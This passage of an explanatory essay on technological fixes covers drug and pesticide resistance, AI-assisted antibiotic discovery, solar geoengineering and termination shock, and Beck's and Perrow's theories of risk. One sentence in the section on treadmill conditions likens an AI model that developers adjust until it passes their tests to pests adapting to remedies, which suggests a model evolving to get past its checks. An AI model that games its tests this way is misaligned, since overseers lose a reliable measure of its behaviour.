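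Such estimates depend on models where hospitals test few patients, and they may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, in which resistance accounted for a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than the models suggested. American estimates rose from about 35,000 deaths a year in 2019 to 50,800 in 2026, but Discover Magazine's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million and 50,800 Deaths* reports that the government's totals cannot be compared between reports.

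The trend differs by age. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by over 80 per cent among people aged 70 and older. Naghavi and colleagues expect yearly deaths to rise by about 70 per cent between 2022 and 2050, with much of the increase due to the growing number of old people. They expect years of healthy life lost to rise by only about 9 per cent.

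The deaths attributed to resistance are also estimated by comparison with a world in which every antibiotic works, not one without antibiotics. A patient whose infection resists every drug is in roughly the same position as a patient in 1930. Resistance alone therefore removes a remedy's benefit but seldom leaves people worse off than before they had it. In terms of the ratio *r*, the returning problem is at most about as large as the original, and it comes back after years or decades of relief. Pesticides can leave people worse off than before because they also kill the pests' predators.

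### Why few new antibiotics arrive

When pests and microbes adapt to each remedy, people keep their level of control only if new remedies arrive as fast as old ones fail. WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* reports that the number of antibacterial agents in clinical trials fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025. Only 15 of the 90 counted as innovative, and only five worked against at least one of the bacteria that WHO ranks as most critical. Regulators had approved 17 new agents against priority bacteria since July 2017, but only two belonged to a new chemical class. Bacteria that resist one member of a class often resist other members, so the other 15 approved agents may not stay effective as long.

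Low sales explain much of the shortage of new antibiotics. A patient takes an antibiotic for a week or two but may take a cholesterol drug for decades. Doctors also have good reason to keep a new antibiotic in reserve, which further reduces what the company earns. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018, sold less than a million dollars' worth of it that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Since 2022 England's health service has paid the makers of two antibiotics a fixed yearly fee, regardless of how many patients need the drugs, so that the companies do not lose money when doctors hold back.

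### Antibiotics designed with AI

Researchers hope artificial intelligence will speed up the search for new compounds. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative models to propose more than 29 million molecules against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and hospital infections. Filters reduced these to about 90. MIT News reports that the team made and tested 22 of them, and that six were strongly active against drug-resistant strains in a dish. The best, DN1, cleared a resistant skin infection in mice. A non-profit company is now modifying DN1 and NG1, a companion compound against gonorrhoea.

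*Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization* reports that many computer-designed molecules are impossible to make. *SyntheMol-RL* presents a program that avoids this problem by searching 46 billion compounds that chemists should be able to assemble from available parts. Of the 79 that its developers made, 13 were potent in the laboratory, and one worked on infected wounds in mice. AI also correctly predicted how enterololin, an antibiotic that researchers at McMaster University in Canada discovered, attacks bacteria. According to McMaster, the team hoped in October 2025 to be ready for human trials within three years. Dillon (2026), in *McMaster researcher awarded more than $2M from Weston Family Foundation*, reports new funding for the preclinical work.

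Radical Numerics (2026), a San Francisco company, announced in October that doctors had given a patient phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, after its AI model redesigned the protein these phages use to target bacteria. The patient's *E. coli* infection had reportedly resisted both antibiotics and existing phages. The company has not disclosed the outcome (TechRadar, *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus*, 2026), so the case is not yet evidence that the treatment works.

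A faster search would help with only the first stage of drug development. Human trials would still take years, and the manufacturer would still have to make a profit on a drug that doctors try to prescribe sparingly. Bacteria may also adapt to the new drug, as they did to earlier ones. DN1 might remain effective longer than most because it seems to disrupt the bacterial membrane in several ways and does not depend on one protein that a single mutation could alter, but nobody has yet used it widely enough to find out.

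### Refuges for susceptible insects

Farmers can also slow the evolution of resistance without a new compound. Since 1996 they have planted more than a billion hectares of Bt crops, which carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* for proteins that kill certain insects. To delay resistance to these proteins, farmers leave refuges of ordinary plants where susceptible insects can survive and breed.

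Refuges work best when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect survives the crop only if it inherits a resistant copy of the gene from both parents. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is resistant, so that one insect in a million has two. A million insects hatch, 900,000 of them on Bt plants and 100,000 in refuges. About one insect survives on the Bt plants, and nearly all of its possible mates are ordinary insects from the refuges. Their offspring have only one resistant copy each, so the crop kills those that feed on it. By this arithmetic, the resistant copy becomes less than 1 per cent more common in a generation and takes over a hundred generations to make up half of all copies, compared with four generations if one copy were enough for an insect to survive.

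The dose matters for the same reason. In the simple model at the start, a deadlier poison brought on resistance sooner, but with refuges, a dose high enough to kill insects with only one copy of a resistance gene delays it. *Western corn rootworm abundance, injury to corn, and resistance to Cry3Bb1* adds that resistance should be rare at the outset and should put the insects that have it at a disadvantage. Bt maize never produced a high dose against the rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots, and resistant beetles were damaging fields in Iowa by 2009.

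Experience with the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton, supports the theory. In Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, it stayed susceptible to Bt cotton for a decade. Officials then released billions of sterile moths among the survivors, and in 2018 the US government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton. In India, few farmers planted the required refuges, and the insect evolved resistance to cotton with one Bt protein by about 2010 and to cotton with two by about 2015. The contrast is large, though the countries also differ in other ways, including farm size and seed quality.

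Refuges can help even when conditions are poor. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* describes a mutation in northern China that protects insects carrying only one copy of it. The mutation became about a hundred times as common between 2006 and 2016, then stopped spreading as farmers planted less Bt cotton and more of other crops. Worldwide, however, cases of resistance making a Bt crop less effective in the field rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020.

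A farmer who plants a refuge loses part of the harvest, while neighbours share the benefit, so each farmer is tempted to leave it to the others. American seed companies now sell maize seed with 5 or 10 per cent ordinary seed already mixed in. This is a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, because the farmer no longer has to decide to plant a refuge.

### Using existing remedies differently

Under integrated pest management, farmers spray only when the damage prevented would cost them more than the spray. If spraying costs $30 a hectare and kills 75 per cent of the caterpillars, and each caterpillar per plant would destroy $20 worth of crop per hectare, spraying pays only above two caterpillars per plant. *Enhancing Integrated Pest Management in GM Cotton Systems Using Host Plant Resistance* adds that farmers should protect the pests' natural enemies and prefer sprays that spare them. In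 1986 Indonesia banned 57 insecticides on rice because they were killing spiders and other predators of the brown planthopper, a destructive insect. Insecticide use fell by more than half over the next few years, while rice harvests kept growing.

Doctors can slow resistance by giving several drugs at once, since a microbe that resists one will usually die from another. An untreated patient with HIV makes about ten billion virus particles a day, and copying errors change any particular letter of the viral genome in about 3 of every 100,000 copies. Roughly 300,000 of each day's particles carry a given mutation and about nine carry a given pair, but a given set of three turns up only about once in ten years. If resistance to each drug takes one mutation, three drugs together can suppress the virus when one cannot. Combinations also slow resistance in tuberculosis. In a British trial published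 in 1950, bacteria became resistant in about two-thirds of patients on streptomycin alone and in about a tenth of those who took a second drug with it. The benefit disappears if the microbe already resists one of the drugs or if patients take them one at a time.

Stewardship, which means using antibiotics only where they are needed, has a mixed record. Finnish doctors cut their use of erythromycin and related drugs in the early 1990s, and the share of strep bacteria resistant to erythromycin fell from about 17 to 9 per cent in four years. But when doctors in a Swedish county cut their use of another antibiotic, trimethoprim, by 85 per cent for two years, resistance hardly changed, probably because resistance put the bacteria at little disadvantage.

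Reducing antibiotic use would probably bring modest gains worldwide. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared resistance and antibiotic use across 114 countries and estimated that a 10 per cent reduction in use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year. That is about 3 per cent of such deaths and 0.5 per cent of all deaths from bacterial disease. The figure is uncertain because comparisons between countries cannot fully separate the effects of antibiotic use from those of poverty or sanitation. A general cut could do more harm than good in places where people die for lack of antibiotics.

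Preventing infections avoids that conflict, because people who do not fall ill need no antibiotic. After American children began receiving a vaccine against pneumococcus in 2000, infections with penicillin-resistant strains in the blood and other normally sterile parts of the body fell by about 80 per cent among those under two. A strain the vaccine did not cover then spread, and in 2010 manufacturers added it to a new version. Vaccines can therefore also need repeated updating, though a few have wiped out a disease entirely. Cleaning and isolation also help in hospitals. In 2019 the CDC, the American public health agency, credited prevention and infection control with reducing deaths from resistant infections by 18 per cent overall and by nearly 30 per cent in hospitals.

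Naghavi and colleagues also estimated that a steady supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *E. coli*, would avert 11 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050. They estimated that better treatment of severe infections and wider access to suitable antibiotics would avert 92 million deaths. The second figure covers deaths from infection more broadly, so it exaggerates the advantage of better care, which also requires drugs that still work. But the comparison suggests that new drugs are neither the only answer nor the most valuable one. Governments have been slow to act. Nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan against resistance, but only 42 countries fund, use and check theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

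### The conditions for a treadmill

This cycle of remedy and resistance arises when members of the target population differ, pass their differences on as they reproduce, and survive or die according to the remedy. Car crashes meet none of these conditions, so the use of seat belts does not select for crashes in which seat belts fail. Smokers who cover the ventilation holes in a cigarette filter adapt by changing their own behaviour, which the next generation of smokers does not inherit. An AI model that developers keep adjusting until it passes their tests may be a closer parallel to pests and microbes.

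Each successful measure weakens one of these conditions. Variants that can survive several drugs at once are very rare, vaccines leave fewer microbes to reproduce, and refuges and thresholds let ordinary insects survive alongside resistant ones. Replacing a failed poison with a new one leaves all three conditions in place. Many of the better measures still count as technique in Ellul's broad sense, and most delay the problem without ending it. But farmers and doctors can often apply them with compounds they already have.

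## Solar geoengineering and problems that are masked, not removed

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Unlike a pesticide, it has no living target that could evolve resistance. But it does not remove the carbon dioxide that warms the planet, so the cooling lasts only as long as someone keeps renewing it. This is masking, which means suppressing an effect while its cause remains or grows. Ellul's factory workers masked a problem in the same way when they took tranquillisers to endure a pace of work that never slowed.

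### How the particles would work

Most research concerns stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about 0.5 °C for a few years, as LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* notes.

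Sulphur from chimneys and exhausts falls as acid rain within days or weeks. The stratosphere has no rain, so particles there typically stay up for 12 to 18 months, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026). A tonne of sulphur therefore cools the planet far more when released there, but a programme would have to replace most of its particles every year or so.

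Geo News' *Scientists warn of new risks linked to plan to dim the Sun* (2026) reports an estimate that about 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide would cool the planet by 0.6 to 1 °C. Given how long the particles last, aircraft would have to deliver roughly that much each year. The amount is uncertain because researchers' estimates of some basic aerosol physics still differ by a factor of two.

Solar geoengineering would cost little by the standards of climate policy. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) assumes $50 billion for the initial hardware and $12.5 billion a year to run a very large programme. In 2020 Wake Smith, who studies the aircraft such a programme would need, estimated about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, which is less than 0.02 per cent of the world's economic output.

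The particles would not remove carbon dioxide from the air. The oceans absorb about a quarter of the carbon dioxide people emit, which makes them more acidic. The pH of surface seawater has fallen by about 0.1 since the industrial revolution. Because the pH scale is logarithmic, that means about 26 per cent more hydrogen ions. Corals and shellfish have more trouble building skeletons and shells in more acidic water, even if it is cooler. The particles would also alter rainfall and speed up reactions that destroy ozone, delaying the recovery that the ozone treaty began.

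The amount of cooling would also have to increase. The Nation Thailand reports that people are now warming the planet by about 0.27 °C per decade, a record rate. If that rate continued, a programme to hold the temperature steady would have to add 0.27 °C of cooling every decade, and after fifty years it would be masking about 1.35 °C of warming. While the programme ran, people might suffer much less from heat, so the ratio *r* could be well below 1. But the masked warming would be at least as large as the warming the programme set out to treat, and it would keep growing until emissions stopped.

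### How fast the warming would return

If a large solar geoengineering programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years instead of decades, as a simple energy balance shows. Researchers call this termination shock.

Treat the air, the land and the upper ocean as one box. *T* is how much the box has warmed since the injections stopped, and *F* is the extra energy it absorbs once the particles have gone, in watts per square metre. *C* is the heat it takes to warm the box by one degree. *λ* is the extra heat the planet sends back to space for each degree of warming. The heat going in, minus the heat going out, warms the box:

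*C* d*T*/d*t* = *F* − *λT*

Warming stops when *λT* has grown to equal *F*, so the final warming is *F*/*λ*. Starting from zero, the solution is

*T*(*t*) = (*F*/*λ*)(1 − e^(−*λt*/*C*))

Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model*, fitted such equations to twelve large climate models. The averages were 7.7 watt-years per square metre per degree for *C* and 1.11 watts per square metre per degree for *λ*. If the particles hide 1 °C of eventual warming, *F* is 1.11 watts per square metre. Once the particles are gone, 63 per cent of that warming returns in *C*/*λ*, or about 6.9 years.

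This leaves out the deep ocean, which draws heat from the surface for centuries. *The physics of climate change* (2018) puts the upper ocean's response time at about 6 years and the deep ocean's at about 600. For the first few decades the deep ocean hardly warms, so its effect is to add a second loss of heat, *γT*, with *γ* at about 0.7:

*C* d*T*/d*t* = *F* − (*λ* + *γ*)*T*

| Years after injections stop | Warming, simple model | Warming, with the deep ocean |
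|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 °C | 0.13 °C |
| 5 | 0.51 °C | 0.42 °C |
| 10 | 0.76 °C | 0.55 °C |
| 20 | 0.94 °C | 0.61 °C |

The last column agrees well with more detailed work. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011) found that about 40 per cent of the eventual warming occurs within five years, and Parker and Irvine cite simulations in which about half occurs within ten years.

How much warming returns in the first decade after the programme stops depends on what "1 °C of masked warming" means. In the table, it means warming that would have taken centuries to arrive in full. If it instead means that the surface is already 1 °C cooler than it would be without the particles, the programme must be reflecting more sunlight than in the table's case, about 1.8 watts per square metre. About 0.9 °C then returns in the first decade.

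So the hidden warming would return at two to three times the present rate, on top of any warming greenhouse gases were adding at the time. If they were adding it at today's rate, the total would be roughly 0.8 to 1.2 °C in ten years. The multiple is slightly lower if the planet is already warming faster than 0.27 °C per decade. Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026) describes a study by Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf that found 0.35 °C per decade since 2015.

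The planet would end up no hotter than if people had cut emissions just as much and never used the particles. The extra harm comes from the speed of the warming, which gives farmers, forests and coastal cities less time to adapt.

### Parker and Irvine's case for backup

Parker and Irvine accepted that termination shock would be dangerous but thought it fairly unlikely. It can happen only if the programme is masking a lot of warming, stops suddenly and stays off for many months. They argued that operators could safely switch off a programme that cools the planet by less than a few tenths of a degree, and could phase out a larger one. Limiting the warming from removing the particles to 0.2 °C per decade would make the phase-out take about 50 years per degree of cooling. Warming from greenhouse gases, at present rates, would bring the total to more than double that limit.

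A sudden stop would also take time to do damage. Particles decline by about 63 per cent in a year, so 92 per cent remain after one month and 50 per cent after eight. With this decline included, the simple model gives less than 0.01 °C of warming in the first three months and about 0.05 °C in the first year. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* allows a year or two for restarting, while Parker and Irvine wanted the restart done within a few months.

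They proposed keeping spare aircraft and equipment in several countries. A terrorist would then have to disable hundreds of planes at many airfields and the spares as well, though they conceded that a cyberattack might stop everything at once. They thought economic collapse was unlikely to stop the programme, because the combined output of the twenty largest economies would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before the programme cost them 1 per cent of what was left. The Second World War reduced Europe's output by about 21 per cent. No single government could end the cooling either, because another could resume it.

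The political theorist McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replied that a backup system can also fail. A complete "shadow" infrastructure would at least double the cost, and with so much at stake, people would want a backup for that too. She also noted that spreading a programme across countries can make it more likely to fail. If four countries each make one essential part, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the whole programme has about a 4 per cent chance of stopping that year. Two complete and independent systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, would both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years.

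That second figure also shows why the regress can end. If the layers are independent, two or three are enough, and spare aircraft cost much less to store than to fly. In the report's terms, *r* for the technical problem is far below 1. But a war could disable both systems, and so could a fault in software they share.

McKinnon's political objection is harder to answer. Whoever owns a backup can influence the global temperature, so rivals will want their own, and some might gain by sabotaging the others. Parker and Irvine's optimism depends on governments avoiding "wanton irrationality", yet governments have had overwhelming reasons to cut emissions for decades and have not cut them enough. The comparison is imperfect because cutting emissions is expensive for each country and mostly benefits others, whereas a large country could keep replenishing the particles by itself for a small part of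 its budget and would gain more than it spent.

Parker and Irvine conceded that the feature that makes a shock less likely also makes the programme harder to end. If poor countries found the particles were disrupting their rains, they might have no way to stop the programme. Continuing the cooling would then protect most people from a sudden shock while harming those with the least say.

### Cleaner ship fuel

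Sulphur pollution from ships brightens low clouds over the ocean, which accidentally cools the planet. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, cut the sulphur allowed in most ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent to protect health. Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues had estimated in 2018 that the rule would prevent well over 100,000 early deaths a year. By removing some of this cooling, the rule also unmasked a small amount of warming.

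How much is in dispute. These are the main estimates of the extra energy absorbed, with the warming that the energy balance above implies after ten years, once it allows for the deep ocean:

| Estimate | Extra energy, global average | Implied warming after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Gettelman and colleagues, 2024 | 0.12 W/m² | 0.06 °C |
| Tianle Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | About 0.14 W/m² | 0.07 °C |
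| James Hansen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.5 W/m² | 0.25 °C |

Yuan's team's figure of 0.2 watts per square metre was an average over the ocean alone, which covers about 70 per cent of the Earth. The team called the change an "inadvertent geoengineering termination shock" and thought it could double the rate of warming in the 2020s. Zeke Hausfather and Piers Forster had calculated in 2023 that the rule would add only about 0.05 °C by 2050. Only Hansen's figure comes close to a shock by Parker and Irvine's standard of a few tenths of a degree.

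The scientists disagree because many things change clouds. Goessling, Rackow and Jung (2024), in *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo*, found that the Earth reflected less sunlight in 2023 than in any year since at least 1940, mainly because it had fewer low clouds. This explained about 0.2 °C of that year's exceptional heat. Cleaner ship fuel, natural variation or warming itself could have reduced the cloud cover, and the researchers could not separate the three. They cite an estimate that cleaner ship fuel, the solar cycle and a large undersea eruption together added less than 0.1 °C.

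Shipping is only one source of the aerosol pollution that masks warming. Roberts puts the warming hidden by all human aerosol pollution at around 0.5 °C, though estimates vary widely, and much of it will appear as countries burn less coal and oil. For now, greenhouse gases remain the main cause of warming. Climate Change Tracker's *Historic Human-Induced and Observed Global Warming* attributes roughly 80 per cent of the current rate of warming to their continued build-up.

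The sulphur limit on ship fuel is a poor example of the escalation Ellul described, even though it remedied one technical problem and made another worse. The limit exposed warming that greenhouse gases had caused and the dirty fuel had masked. On most estimates, it has also done much more good than harm.

### Whether the prospect weakens emission cuts

The most common objection to solar geoengineering is that people who expect a cheap remedy will do less about emissions, which economists call moral hazard. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist quoted in O'Callaghan's *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026), says the field was long taboo, partly because people saw it as a way to deter emission cuts. Her account explains the field's reputation but isn't evidence that the prospect of geoengineering makes people do less about emissions.

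Several teams have looked for the effect in individuals. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) let more than 650 Germans spend real money on carbon offsets after telling some of them about stratospheric aerosols. Those who had learned about the aerosols bought more offsets, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo (2024) ran a larger test on 2,284 Americans. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about climate change in general, and a third about an unrelated topic. Participants could then give money they had earned to climate charities and follow links to petitions, and they answered questions about a carbon tax. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between any two is around a tenth of a standard deviation, so the experiment could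 have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

Other results are less reassuring. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that Americans supported emission cuts less after reading that geoengineering was a major solution, because they worried less. Support also fell when the text described geoengineering as disastrous, but not when the text called it a small part of the answer. In a British experiment, Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon (2014) found that people who doubted climate change were more likely to say the prospect of geoengineering would make them less willing to change their own behaviour.

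On balance, reading a short text about geoengineering does not seem to make most people care less about emissions. But critics worry more about how governments and oil companies would respond, which experiments cannot easily test. A government could rationally cut emissions less. If damage grows with the square of warming, a little extra warming does a third less damage at 2 °C than at 3 °C. A programme that reliably masked one of three degrees of warming would therefore reduce the apparent benefit of each further emission cut by a third, and would leave the world exposed to a larger shock if it ever failed.

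### Buying time, and for how long

Advocates of research make Weinberg's argument that a fix can "buy time". Dakota Gruener, who runs the non-profit Reflective, wants faster and more open research, and her group has published a database of what scientists don't yet know. Such research doesn't commit anyone to using the particles, and it could reveal a reason not to. As cleaner energy removes the accidental cooling from pollution, a much smaller amount of sulphur in the stratosphere could replace it.

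Opponents want governments to agree never to use the technology. Church (2026) makes this case in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, written for the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group. She argues that nobody can test the full effects without running a large programme for a long time, which would turn the Earth into a laboratory, and that research tends to make deployment seem normal. Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, objects that the particles would relieve the symptoms of the climate crisis without addressing its causes.

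A third group would use the particles only alongside deep emission cuts. In 2015 David Keith and Douglas MacMartin proposed a temporary programme that would halve the rate of warming. Experts consulted for *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing from the British Parliament's science office, said solar geoengineering could never be a solution on its own.

Temporary solar geoengineering is the most defensible plan, but "temporary" could mean a very long time. When emissions reach zero, the warming that has to be masked stops growing, but it does not shrink much, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Ending the geoengineering without letting the warming return would require removing that carbon dioxide. Each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so undoing 1 °C means removing about 2,200 billion tonnes, or some 55 years of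 present emissions. At an optimistic $100 a tonne, this would cost $220 trillion, about twice the world's yearly output. Otherwise, people would have to let the warming return slowly and adapt to it, so in either case geoengineering would only postpone expensive work.

### Money, trials and bans by late 2026

POST estimates worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at around $340 million, half of it public. Private funding is growing quickly. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, has raised $60 million from investors, roughly POST's lower bound for all commercial and philanthropic funding in 2025.

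Outdoor trials have been few and small. LatestLY counts two completed experiments since 2008 that released aerosols, one in Russia and one in Britain, while public opposition stopped others planned in Britain and Sweden. ARIA, a British government research agency, is due to support five more small outdoor experiments, although the government says it has no plans to deploy the technology.

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launches balloons of sulphur dioxide without waiting for governments and sells "cooling credits" for them. LatestLY reports that, by the company's own count, it has released 213 balloons. That is far too few to affect the climate measurably. Mexico responded to the company's early launches by banning the practice over Mexican territory. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that the company took in $10,328 in November, spent more than twice that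 and had enough cash for about 13 months. The venture seems more important as a test of whether anyone will stop such a company than as a way to cool the planet.

Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Church reports that the Council of the European Union called in April 2026 for a moratorium on deployment. Church wanted a permanent ban, and says that African ministers and a growing number of Pacific island states favour one. In May the UN Environment Programme concluded that the science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution. It also called for more research, which Church thought contradicted its findings.

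No binding international agreement deals specifically with solar geoengineering research. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) warns that governments and companies are increasingly pursuing the technology for strategic advantage while rules lag behind. But *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) provides four scenarios set in 2036 that policymakers can use to rehearse decisions. In November, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reported that researchers, advocates and funders had met privately in Iceland to discuss intervening in the climate.

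## Risk society and safeguards that add hazards

In *Risk Society*, the sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992) argued that people could no longer identify most of the important hazards of industrial society without help from experts. If a solar geoengineering programme disrupted the rains, for example, farmers who lost their crops could not tell on their own whether the programme was to blame. They would have to ask scientists, and the best informed might work for the programme. The book was first published in German in 1986 and sold some 60,000 copies within five years, which Burgess, Wardman and Mythen, in *Considering Risk*, call unprecedented for a work of social science other than a textbook.

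### Hazards that only science can detect

Beck repeats a story that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century choked on the fumes of London's sewage before they could drown. Anyone could smell that hazard, but people learn of radiation or a trace of pesticide only through measurements and theories, so whoever does the measuring has a say in whether the hazard officially exists. Companies accused of causing harm also employ scientists to dispute the evidence and suggest other causes, so the producers of a hazard help decide what counts as proof of it.

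Averages can hide a hazard too. In 1985 a West German council of environmental experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", but added that some children living near factories had dangerous levels. Beck compares this to two men with two apples. One man eats both, so on average they have eaten one each. Limits for single substances can also miss the combined effect of several. If ten pollutants harm the liver in the same way, and someone takes in each at 30 per cent of its limit, each one tests as safe, but together they amount to three times a safe dose.

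In their introduction to Beck's book, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne give a British example. Farm workers complained that herbicides were making them ill, and the government asked its Pesticides Advisory Committee, made up largely of toxicologists, to investigate. The committee read the laboratory studies and found no risk. The workers returned with more medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdotal. When the public pressed it again, the committee said the herbicide was safe if made and used under the correct conditions. The workers knew that farms often did not meet these conditions because instructions got lost, protective clothing was inadequate and people sprayed in the wrong weather to get the job done. The toxicologists may have assessed the chemical correctly, but the workers' complaint was about the effects of spraying it under actual farm conditions.

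It can also be hard to find anyone to blame. If a nursing mother in Munich has pesticide in her milk, the farmers can say that European farm policy pushes them into intensive production. The manufacturer can point to its licence, and the officials who issued the licence can point to their scientific advisers, who do not farm. Beck described this as a general complicity matched by a general lack of responsibility, and in a later book he called it "organised irresponsibility". Everyone may have followed the rules, so punishing rule-breakers would not help. But Beck made the situation sound more hopeless than it is. Courts can make a producer pay for harm without proof that it broke a rule, and the pesticides the council had found in mothers' milk were already off the market.

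### Side effects and politics

Beck called the wider process reflexive modernization, meaning that modern societies, once occupied with mastering nature and escaping tradition, increasingly have to deal with the results of their own development. He used "reflexive" in a sense closer to reflex than to careful thought. A society can undermine itself through side effects that nobody intended or noticed, whether or not anyone reflects on them. In a 2006 lecture Beck used the example of CFCs, a group of refrigerants. About 45 years passed between their discovery and 1974, when chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer. No committee could have weighed that danger in 1930, because nobody yet suspected it.

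The British sociologist Anthony Giddens independently developed similar ideas. He distinguished external risks, such as floods and bad harvests, from "manufactured" risks, which people create by applying new knowledge. An insurer can price flood cover from a long record of floods, but a new kind of reactor has no such record. Beck treated insurance as a test and wrote that nuclear plants were not privately insurable. This is only partly right, because American reactors do carry private cover, and an industry pool raises the total to about $16 billion per accident. But the Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at over 23 trillion yen, roughly ten times as much.

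Beck's diagnosis resembles Ellul's argument that technique's problems call for more technique. But Ellul thought experts would remove each hazard from public argument by turning it into a technical problem, while Beck expected hazards to bring technical decisions into politics. As long as people blamed bark beetles for West Germany's dying forests, they left the problem to foresters. Once they blamed industry, they began to argue publicly about power stations, exhaust pipes and other matters that companies had regarded as their own business. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck later asked how people could break with the "automatisms of modernization" and recover an open future.

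The case of the forests partly supports both men. In 1983, after a public outcry, West Germany ordered large power stations to cut their sulphur emissions, which fell steeply by the end of the decade. The issue had become a political question again, as Beck expected, but the government responded by having scrubbers fitted to chimneys, and nobody had to use less electricity. The forests did not die on the scale that people had feared, though it is uncertain how much the scrubbers helped.

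Beck also thought hazards could restrict politics. He warned that emergencies might become the normal condition, and that a system of perfect control would mean "some kind of dictatorship in everyday life". He also noted that businesses could profit from risks, since he thought the demand for protection from them, unlike hunger, could never be satisfied. A company may profit from both the hazard and the protection, as when dicamba drift gave farmers a reason to buy dicamba-tolerant seed.

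### Whether life has become more dangerous

People in rich countries live longer than ever, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hazards increasingly dominate their societies. Life expectancy at birth in West Germany rose from about 67 years in 1950 to about 75 in 1986, and in Germany today it is about 81. In an interview with Edge, Giddens agreed that life in the Middle Ages was riskier. He said the notion of risk has more to do with how people manage the future than with how dangerous the world is.

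Beck's point about averages also applies here, because a rising average can hide people whose lives have become more dangerous. Some damage arrives late. The German experts reported in 1985 that the subsoil was still breaking down most of the nitrate from fertiliser, but warned that more of it might reach deep groundwater years or decades later. Their concern was reasonable, since about a quarter of the monitoring wells in German farming areas now exceed the European limit for nitrate. But delayed damage would have to be enormous to outweigh six extra years of life.

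Rare catastrophes are a better argument, because they do not affect mortality figures until they happen. Beck wrote that any chance of a nuclear accident, however small, is too large "when one accident means annihilation". His argument is persuasive about nuclear war but less so about reactors. Chernobyl exploded in the year his book appeared, and a group of United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Other estimates are several times higher. But per unit of electricity, air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear power, accidents included. Someone who rejects reactors because any risk of an accident is unacceptable may end up with the larger and certain harm from coal.

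In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, so it picks out the ones that fit its moral concerns and often blames them on people it already distrusts. The Lele of central Africa suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. Douglas and Wildavsky thought the same process led Americans who distrusted big organisations to worry about industrial pollution.

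Beck agreed with much of this. He wrote that risks are "particularly open to social definition and construction", and that their effect on society does not depend on whether the science behind them is valid. But he also insisted that polluted rivers and dying trees are real. Both views can be right, because culture may explain which dangers people worry about without showing how much harm each one does. Lead, for example, damages children's brains regardless of what campaigners against it think of big business.

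### Normal accidents

Beck wrote that there is no perfect system and no perfect human being to run one. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had developed a similar idea into a theory of accidents. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) used the case to introduce the idea of a normal accident. Such accidents may be rare, but he thought some systems were bound to have them sooner or later. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

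Perrow thought the danger came from combining two features, complex interactions and tight coupling. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly that there is no time to work out what has gone wrong. In the American power grid, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in measurements in Albany, New York. A university is complex but has enough slack to absorb mistakes, while a dam is tightly coupled but engineers understand how its parts interact.

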